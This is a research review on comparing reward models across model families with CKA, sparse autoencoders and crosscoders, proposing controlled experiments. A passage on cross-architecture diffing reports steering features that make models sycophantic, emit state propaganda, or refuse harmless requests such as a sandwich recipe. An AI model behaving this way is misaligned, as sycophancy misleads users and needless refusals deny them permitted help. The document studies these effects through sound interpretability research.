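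Gröger and colleagues applied their calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For CKA, the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the distances between them.

The neighbour evidence can also depend on the size of the collection. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged theirs from 1,024 to 15 million examples, the overlap between their vision and language models fell from 13.5 to 0.8 percent. In a small collection, two models may share a nearest neighbour only because there is nothing closer. With millions of examples, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model, so the two no longer match. Koepke and colleagues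 conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently. However, the overlap between models of the same modality remained stable as the collection grew.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates which inputs are related from how far apart they are, and finds convergence in the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. But Shi, Han and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the tree links shared by two models were between nearest neighbours, so the trees add little independent evidence.

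They also question whether global convergence has been ruled out. Calibrating the best match over all layers can remove a real trend, because the chance level of CKA may rise faster with model size than CKA itself. When they compared fixed layers instead, calibrated CKA still rose with size in all four language model families they tested. But this trend is also sensitive to preprocessing. For one family, at middle depth, the correlation between model size and CKA was 0.70 with the original study's preprocessing and −1.00 when they only scaled the activations to unit length. Because a routine preprocessing step can reverse the trend, it is not yet a firm basis for predictions about reward models.

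None of these studies tested reward models, but the strong version of the hypothesis fairly clearly predicts that reward models built on larger and better base models will have increasingly similar hidden states across families, up to rotation and scale. Their scores should also differ less when they are trained on the same preference data. The little evidence on outputs points the other way. The gap between families grew with model size, both over "freedom" and "love" and in the accuracy of the *Skywork-Reward-V2* models, though both results could have other explanations.

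The weaker version, in which models agree only about neighbours or broad categories, predicts less. Llama and Qwen reward models would both separate refusals from answers and code from prose, and since both read text, they should agree more than a vision model and a language model do. But a reward model has to tell apart two responses to the same prompt, and agreement on broad categories helps least with that. In the example with four responses, each response even has the same nearest neighbour in both models. Models with shared representations could also weight their features differently.

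### Controls for a comparison between families

Christian and colleagues have published the checkpoints from their controlled training runs, so anyone could compute the CKA between their Llama and Gemma reward models. But a CKA of 0.7, for example, would be hard to interpret, because they trained only one run for each base and dataset and used only one base per family, which leaves no baseline to compare it with.

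Training several reward models from each base with different seeds would show how much similarity varies for reasons unrelated to the base. However, differences between bases could easily exceed this variation. Runs from one base start with the same weights, and if reward training resembles RL in the PRISM study, their CKA could be close to 1. Almost any other base would then look different, including another Llama model.

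Detecting a family effect requires at least two bases within each family, ideally matched in size across families and at the same stage of instruction tuning. Two Llama and two Gemma bases with three seeds each would give 12 reward models and 66 pairs: 12 pairs with the same base, 18 with different bases from one family, and 36 from different families. If family matters, models in the 18 within-family pairs should be more similar to each other than models in the 36 cross-family pairs.

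Even this design could only suggest an effect, because extra seeds don't add base models. There are only three ways to split four base models into two pairs, so the true families would have a one in three chance of showing the clearest separation by luck. With four base models per family, there are 35 ways to split them into two equal groups, and the chance falls below 3 percent. Gemma 2 comes in only three sizes, so a study with four base models per family would need to include a second generation, such as Gemma 3.

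The other control is an untrained head, a base model with a new, random output layer and no reward training. Its hidden states are those of the base model, so it shows how similar two families were before reward training. *MiniWAM* (2026), which compares features from two visual models, likewise attributes similarity to learning only if it exceeds a random control.

Comparing scores also requires a baseline. If models A and B in the example are given the arbitrary reward directions (0.5, 0.8) and (0.9, −0.4), their scores for the four responses correlate at 0.99 because the topic coordinate dominates both, although neither model has learned anything about preferences. Reversing the sign of B's first weight would make the correlation strongly negative. A study would therefore have to draw many random heads for each base model and check whether the trained reward models agree, or disagree,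 more than the models with random heads do.

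## Learning a shared set of features for two model families

CKA cannot show which features two models share. To find them, researchers have to decide when a direction in a Llama reward model and one in a Gemma reward model count as the same feature. They can train a separate dictionary on each model and match the features afterwards, or train one dictionary on both models at once.

### Matching separately trained dictionaries

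Researchers can match features by when they activate. They run the same text through both models, record how strongly each feature activates at each point in the text, and pair each feature with the one in the other model's dictionary whose activations correlate best with its own. If a Llama feature and a Qwen feature both respond to bold text, they will match even if the two models arrange their coordinates differently.

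Some features will match by luck, however. The dictionaries from *Preference Instability in Reward Models* have 16,384 features each, so a Llama dictionary and a Qwen dictionary form 268 million pairs. Shuffling the texts for one of the models would show how well the best pairs match by chance. Dictionaries also divide concepts differently. One may have a single feature for freedom where the other has separate features for political and personal freedom, neither of which matches it well. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies that matched features this way could pair only a minority of them.

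Another way to match features is to compare how they affect a model's predictions. Multiplying a feature's direction by the unembedding gives one number per token, which estimates how much the feature promotes that token. Two features match if these numbers correlate over the tokens that both vocabularies contain. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* uses both kinds of matching on language models and their fine-tuned versions. This method is harder to apply to reward models because they have no unembedding. Researchers could use the base model's, but it may no longer suit the hidden states after reward training. A feature can also raise the reward without making any particular token more likely.

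The angle between feature directions from two models means very little when the models' coordinates are unrelated, even if the models have the same width. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B both have hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so the cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other is easy to compute. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, and the best match among 131,072 random directions is only about 0.07. Two models with exactly the same features in unrelated coordinates would produce similar values, so a low cosine isn't evidence that one model lacks a feature.

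Angles between feature directions can mislead even within one network, where the coordinates agree. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs with different random seeds on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the dictionaries kept growing more alike for over 1,000 epochs. Their average best-match cosine similarity ended at 0.73, or 2.44 times the chance level. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that when computing power is limited, reconstruction can look finished while the similarity between dictionaries is within 1.5 percent of that between random ones. A Llama dictionary and a Qwen dictionary could therefore differ simply because retraining either one would change its features.

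### Separating retraining from changes in the model

Retraining the SAE causes a related problem when researchers follow one model through fine-tuning. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) fits an SAE at each checkpoint, starting from the SAE for the previous one, so feature 500 should be the same feature at every checkpoint. If its direction changes, the model appears to have changed. But retraining the SAE moves features even if the model stays the same.

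*Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the documentation for a set of released dictionaries, describes a way to measure that movement. A null step retrains the first dictionary with identical settings on activations from the original, unchanged model. If the average cosine between old and new directions is 0.90 after a step of fine-tuning and 0.91 after a null step, the apparent drift is 0.10 with fine-tuning and 0.09 without it, so retraining alone accounts for 90 percent of the drift measured after fine-tuning.

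The released dictionaries come from a small language model fine-tuned on school mathematics. For one layer and one type of SAE, the documentation gives a share of 95.1 percent, or 91.3 percent after correcting for inactive features. It doesn't define the share, but if this is the ratio in the example, hardly any of the drift came from fine-tuning. Christian and colleagues' published checkpoints could be used to track features through preference training in the same way, and the result would need the same control.

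In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) train a single SAE on activations pooled from a Qwen model and all its checkpoints, then freeze it instead of retraining it. Over 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning, most of the change was in about ten features, many of them for formatting such as step breaks. Using one SAE works here only because all the checkpoints share a coordinate system, which Llama and Gemma do not.

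### One dictionary with two sets of directions

A crosscoder is an SAE that learns one dictionary for several models but gives each model its own directions. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic. For two models with activations x_A and x_B on the same text, it computes

f = ReLU( E_A x_A + E_B x_B + c )

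x̂_A = Σ f_i a_i + constant, x̂_B = Σ f_i b_i + constant

loss = ‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ Σ f_i ( ‖a_i‖ + ‖b_i‖ ).

Feature i has one strength, f_i, but two directions, a_i in model A and b_i in model B. The directions can have different numbers of coordinates, and no term in the loss compares them. They belong to one feature because they help reconstruct the two models' activations on the same text.

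If a feature is useful for only one of the models, the penalty shrinks its direction in the other. The relative decoder norm measures this:

R_i = ‖a_i‖ / ( ‖a_i‖ + ‖b_i‖ ).

A value near 1 means the feature is specific to A, a value near 0 means it is specific to B, and a value near 0.5 means it is shared. If the models differ in width, the wider one may have longer vectors for that reason alone. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore divides each norm by the square root of the model's width. Without this correction, a feature whose coordinates have the same typical size in Llama 3.2 3B (width 3,072) and Gemma 2 2B (width 2,304) would have an R of 0.54.

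Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. The shared features almost always pointed the same way in both models, though for a few thousand the two directions had little or negative correlation. Most of the model-specific features were hard to interpret.

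In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that model-specific features activated about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. They attribute this to features competing for space in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the error in both models, so a model-specific feature has to cover more text to be worth including. To counter this, they set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and penalised those less, which made the model-specific features easier to interpret.

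### How the penalty creates false differences

The loss adds the two norms instead of treating a_i and b_i as one long vector. This lets a crosscoder find model-specific features, but it also produces false ones. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025, NeurIPS) identifies two ways this happens.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Take a feature with strength f = 1 that really contributes a vector of length s to a model's activation. The crosscoder chooses a length n to minimise

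(s − n)² + λn,

which gives n = s − λ/2, or zero if s is smaller than λ/2. Let λ be 0.5, and let the feature's true length be 1 in a chat model and 0.2 in its base model. The crosscoder learns lengths of 0.75 and 0, so R makes the feature look exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it too.

In the second, latent decoupling, a crosscoder replaces one shared feature with two separate ones. A shared feature with strength 1 and directions of length 1 adds 2λ to the penalty. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that activate on the same text add λ each, so the total is the same and the penalty does not favor the accurate description.

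Minder and colleagues detect both problems with latent scaling. For each supposedly chat-only feature, they find the multiple β of its contribution that best fits each model's activations, and compare the two:

β_base = the β that minimises Σ ‖ β f_i(x) a_i − h_base(x) ‖², ν = β_base / β_chat.

Here a_i is the feature's direction in the chat model. In the shrinkage example, β_base is 0.2/0.75 = 0.27 and β_chat is 1/0.75 = 1.33, so ν is 0.2, the true ratio. Repeating the calculation on the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reveals shrinkage, and repeating it on the reconstruction reveals decoupling.

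The researchers tested this on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They first trained a crosscoder with the standard penalty and used relative norm to identify 3,176 chat-only features, but latent scaling showed that most of these were also present in the base model. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which drops the penalty on norms and instead keeps only a fixed number of features active across each batch of text. Without the penalty, a feature's small contribution in the base model no longer has to shrink to zero. The limit on active features also discourages the crosscoder from splitting one shared feature into two, because the pair would use up two of the limited places. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed the latent scaling test, including ones for false statements by the user, personal questions to the model and several kinds of refusal.

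To test whether the features also mattered for behaviour, they added chat-only features to the base model's activations, ran these through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's own. Near the start of a response, the half of the BatchTopK features with the most extreme norms closed 50 percent of the gap, and the other half closed 6 percent. With the standard penalty, the features with the most extreme norms did no better than the rest.

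If a study of Llama and Gemma reward models used the standard penalty and counted exclusive features, it would therefore probably overstate the difference between the families. Latent scaling would not work here without changes, because its formula uses a direction from one model to explain the other's activations. Researchers could instead fit a new direction in the second model to the feature's activation strengths, then check whether it explains more of that model's activations than a direction fitted to an unrelated feature with the same frequency.

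### Dictionaries of differences

A model and its own fine-tuned version can be compared more directly. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) subtracted the base model's activations from the chat model's and trained an ordinary SAE on the result, so the SAE's features describe only what changed. The reconstructed differences closed 88 percent of the gap between the two models' predictions, compared with 60 percent for the crosscoder. The crosscoder's reconstruction error alone also closed 60 percent, so the crosscoder missed a lot that affected behaviour.

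Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, also model the difference directly, but in the output of each MLP. They compared a mathematics model with a reasoning model fine-tuned from it. Only about 9 percent of the features concerned reasoning behaviour, such as hesitating before an answer, and almost half looked like features of any language model. A similar study of a reward model and its base might find many features with no obvious connection to preferences.

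Subtracting one model's hidden states from another's requires both models to use the same coordinates. In the earlier example of two models with equal scores, the hidden states (3, 1) and (1, 6) differ by (2, −5), but this difference reflects only the choice of coordinates. Researchers could train one difference dictionary for Llama and its reward model and another for Gemma and its reward model to learn what reward training added in each. But to compare the two resulting lists of features, they would again have to match features across families.

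### Features exclusive to Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS

Crosscoders can in principle compare any two models, but researchers initially used them to compare models with their own fine-tuned versions. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) was the first to apply them across architectures. It compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on Qwen3 8B.

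The two models use different tokenizers, so the researchers expanded a window in each model until both windows contained the same text. If one model has "1989" as a single token and the other has "198" and "9", the windows match once the second contains both pieces. The crosscoder then uses the activation at the last token of each window. This method aligned 99.2 percent of sampled texts for Llama and Qwen. The researchers also rescaled the activations and ignored outliers, because some Qwen activations were ten times as long as the median.

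The dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary in advance. Of its 131,072 features, 90 percent are shared, 5 percent can reconstruct only the first model, and 5 percent can reconstruct only the second. An exclusive feature has a direction of exactly zero in the other model, so it doesn't have to help reconstruct both. In a standard crosscoder, even the 500 most Llama-specific features had an average R of 0.89, so they kept some connection to Qwen. On artificial data in which 102 of 2,048 concepts were exclusive, DFCs found more of the exclusive concepts than standard crosscoders did, but generally produced more false positives.

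Before interpreting any differences, Jiralerspong and Bricken checked that the shared features really corresponded. They took a direction v_A that makes Llama more sycophantic when added to its activations, and found the shared features whose Llama directions were closest to it. They then averaged the same features' Qwen directions:

v_B = Σ c_i b_i / Σ c_i, where c_i is the cosine between v_A and a_i.

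Adding v_B to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in a very similar way. The original direction's highest cosine with any of the dictionary's features was 0.38, so it was not simply one of those features. Sample replies are a fairly loose test of alignment, but the steering would have been very unlikely to work if the paired directions were unrelated.

The researchers trained on 100 million aligned pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web text and half from chat. They then used a language model to label the features and tested promising ones by steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model generates text.

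| Model | Exclusive feature | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Adding it produces propaganda about Tiananmen Square; subtracting it produces a more truthful answer |
| Qwen3 8B | separate features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and "debt trap" diplomacy | Adding one produces official Chinese positions, even on a generic prompt |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | American exceptionalism | Adding it produces assertions of American superiority |
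| GPT-OSS-20B | ChatGPT identity | Adding it makes the model call itself ChatGPT |
| GPT-OSS-20B | refusal over copyright | Adding it leads to refusals of harmless requests, such as a sandwich recipe; subtracting it stops refusals, but the model usually invents the text |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Similar to the Qwen3 feature |

The last row is a partial replication at best, because the DeepSeek model descends from Qwen. The broad Qwen feature appeared in all five runs, which varied the random seed and the share of exclusive features. The American exceptionalism feature appeared in four runs, and the narrower Chinese features appeared in two or three.

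To check exclusivity independently of the crosscoder, the researchers trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate each feature, and steered both models. A language model rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. All the ideological features scored 5, the maximum. DFC features in general scored 5 more often than the most extreme features of a standard crosscoder. But a feature also scores 5 if the map translates it badly, so a score of 5 shows only that this map could not transfer the effect.

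Jiralerspong and Bricken call a feature "exclusive" to claim only that the other model has no direction that corresponds to it linearly. The other model may still have information about the concept, as Llama evidently does about the Chinese Communist Party, even though that feature is exclusive to Qwen. The researchers found that most exclusive features did not reflect meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend the method as a first screening. The number of exclusive features is no evidence of how much two families differ, because they fix it in advance, and two copies of the same model would also get 5 percent each.

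*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) penalises exclusive features in half of its comparisons of settings, so that the crosscoder uses them only when shared features don't suffice. In a comparison of model families, exclusive features that the crosscoder still used despite this penalty would be more convincing evidence of a difference between the families.

### A dictionary that favors sharing

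Ognev and colleagues' SharedSAE has the opposite bias. It learns one dictionary for four base models of about 1 billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, and the loss rewards features whose strengths in one model can be used to reconstruct another model's activations. In half of the training steps, a single model determines which features are active for all four, so that the dictionary can later be used with one model alone.

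The shared dictionary explained 96.6 percent as much variance as a separate SAE for each model. An ordinary crosscoder did much worse, explaining 57 percent of the variance on average and only 23 percent for Gemma. When each model selected features independently, the correlation between the models' feature strengths was 1.8 times as high as with separate dictionaries matched afterwards. The training encourages some of this agreement, evidently without much loss of accuracy.

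Across the four models, scores for how well a shared feature's label described the text that activated it correlated at about 0.9, but scores for the feature's effect on output correlated at only 0.48. This suggests that language models from different families share many features but use them somewhat differently.

After training the dictionary, Ognev and colleagues froze it and attached other models by training only a new encoder and decoder for each. The frozen dictionary fitted Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which was not in the original set, as well as that model's own SAE did. It might fit a reward model equally well, though nobody has tested this.

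### An experiment with two reward models

No published study appears to have trained a crosscoder, or any other shared dictionary, on reward models from two families. The closest studies are *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), which uses crosscoders to compare language models before and after preference training, and one by Zhang and colleagues, who built a dictionary into a reward model, but only for Llama.

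The experiment would start with reward models trained from two different base models on the same preference pairs. Christian and colleagues' Llama and Gemma checkpoints would work, as would the 8B Llama and Qwen models in the *Skywork-Reward-V2* series. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared the same two chat models that the Skywork models were trained from, so their settings would be a natural starting point.

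Their alignment procedure would have to change because it skips special tokens, and a reward model usually computes its score at the special token that ends the sequence. Training a crosscoder their way would therefore leave out the hidden state that determines the reward. Researchers would need to pair the two models' final hidden states for each response and include both preferred and rejected responses in the training text.

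If the dictionary describes the final hidden states, each feature's contribution to a score follows directly. For a preference pair, feature i adds

(f_i⁺ − f_i⁻)·(w_A·a_i) to model A's score gap and (f_i⁺ − f_i⁻)·(w_B·b_i) to model B's,

where w_A and w_B are the two reward directions. The gaps first need a common scale, for example by dividing each model's gaps by their standard deviation. Suppose that a feature for personal freedom is stronger by 2 in one response, and that after rescaling, w_A·a_i is 0.4 in the Llama model and w_B·b_i is 0.1 in the Gemma model. The feature adds 0.8 to the Llama gap and 0.2 to the Gemma gap, so it accounts for 0.6 of their disagreement about that pair.

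However, a crosscoder gives both models the same activation f_i for each feature, which hides any difference in when they activate it. Separate encoders, as in SharedSAE, would show whether the Gemma model gives the freedom feature less weight or activates it less often.

Removing a feature from the final state would only repeat this arithmetic, so the researchers would run the causal test at an earlier layer. They would fit a second dictionary there, subtract one feature's contribution from the residual stream, and let the remaining layers compute a new score. Subtracting only that feature preserves everything the dictionary missed, which would be lost if they substituted the whole reconstruction, as Sun and colleagues did with format features. As a baseline, they would remove random features of similar strength and frequency to measure how much any such change affects the score. They could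 also use the dictionary to translate Fein and colleagues' hedging direction for Llama into the Qwen model. If it corresponds to the Qwen hedging direction, removing it should reduce the Qwen model's bias against hedged answers.

Researchers could attribute a family difference to different available features if the Llama model used a feature that had no counterpart in the Gemma model, even after they used BatchTopK and checked for shrinkage. The feature should reappear when the dictionary is trained with new seeds, and removing it from the Llama model should bring the two models' rankings closer together. To show that the feature was inherited, researchers would also have to find it in Llama before reward training, using the same frozen dictionary. If it appeared only after reward training, the Llama reward model would have learned it from the preference pairs.

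If the two models weighted a feature differently, as in the freedom example, both would activate it on the same responses, but w_A·a_i and w_B·b_i would differ in sign or relative size. Removing the feature would then change the Llama scores much more than the Gemma scores, and changing its contribution in one model to match the other's should reduce their disagreement. The weighting could still come from the base model. If several reward models from each base, trained with different random output layers, all ended up with the weighting typical of their base, chance in the output layer probably wouldn't explain the difference.

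As with CKA, a claim about whole families would need several reward models from each base and several bases from each family. The experiment might also fail to distinguish between the two explanations, because a dictionary mostly captures the largest variations in the hidden states and may miss the differences between two responses to the same prompt. If most of the disagreement came from what the dictionary missed, its features would explain little of it, however well they matched. Training the dictionary to reproduce the score gaps as well as the hidden states might solve this.
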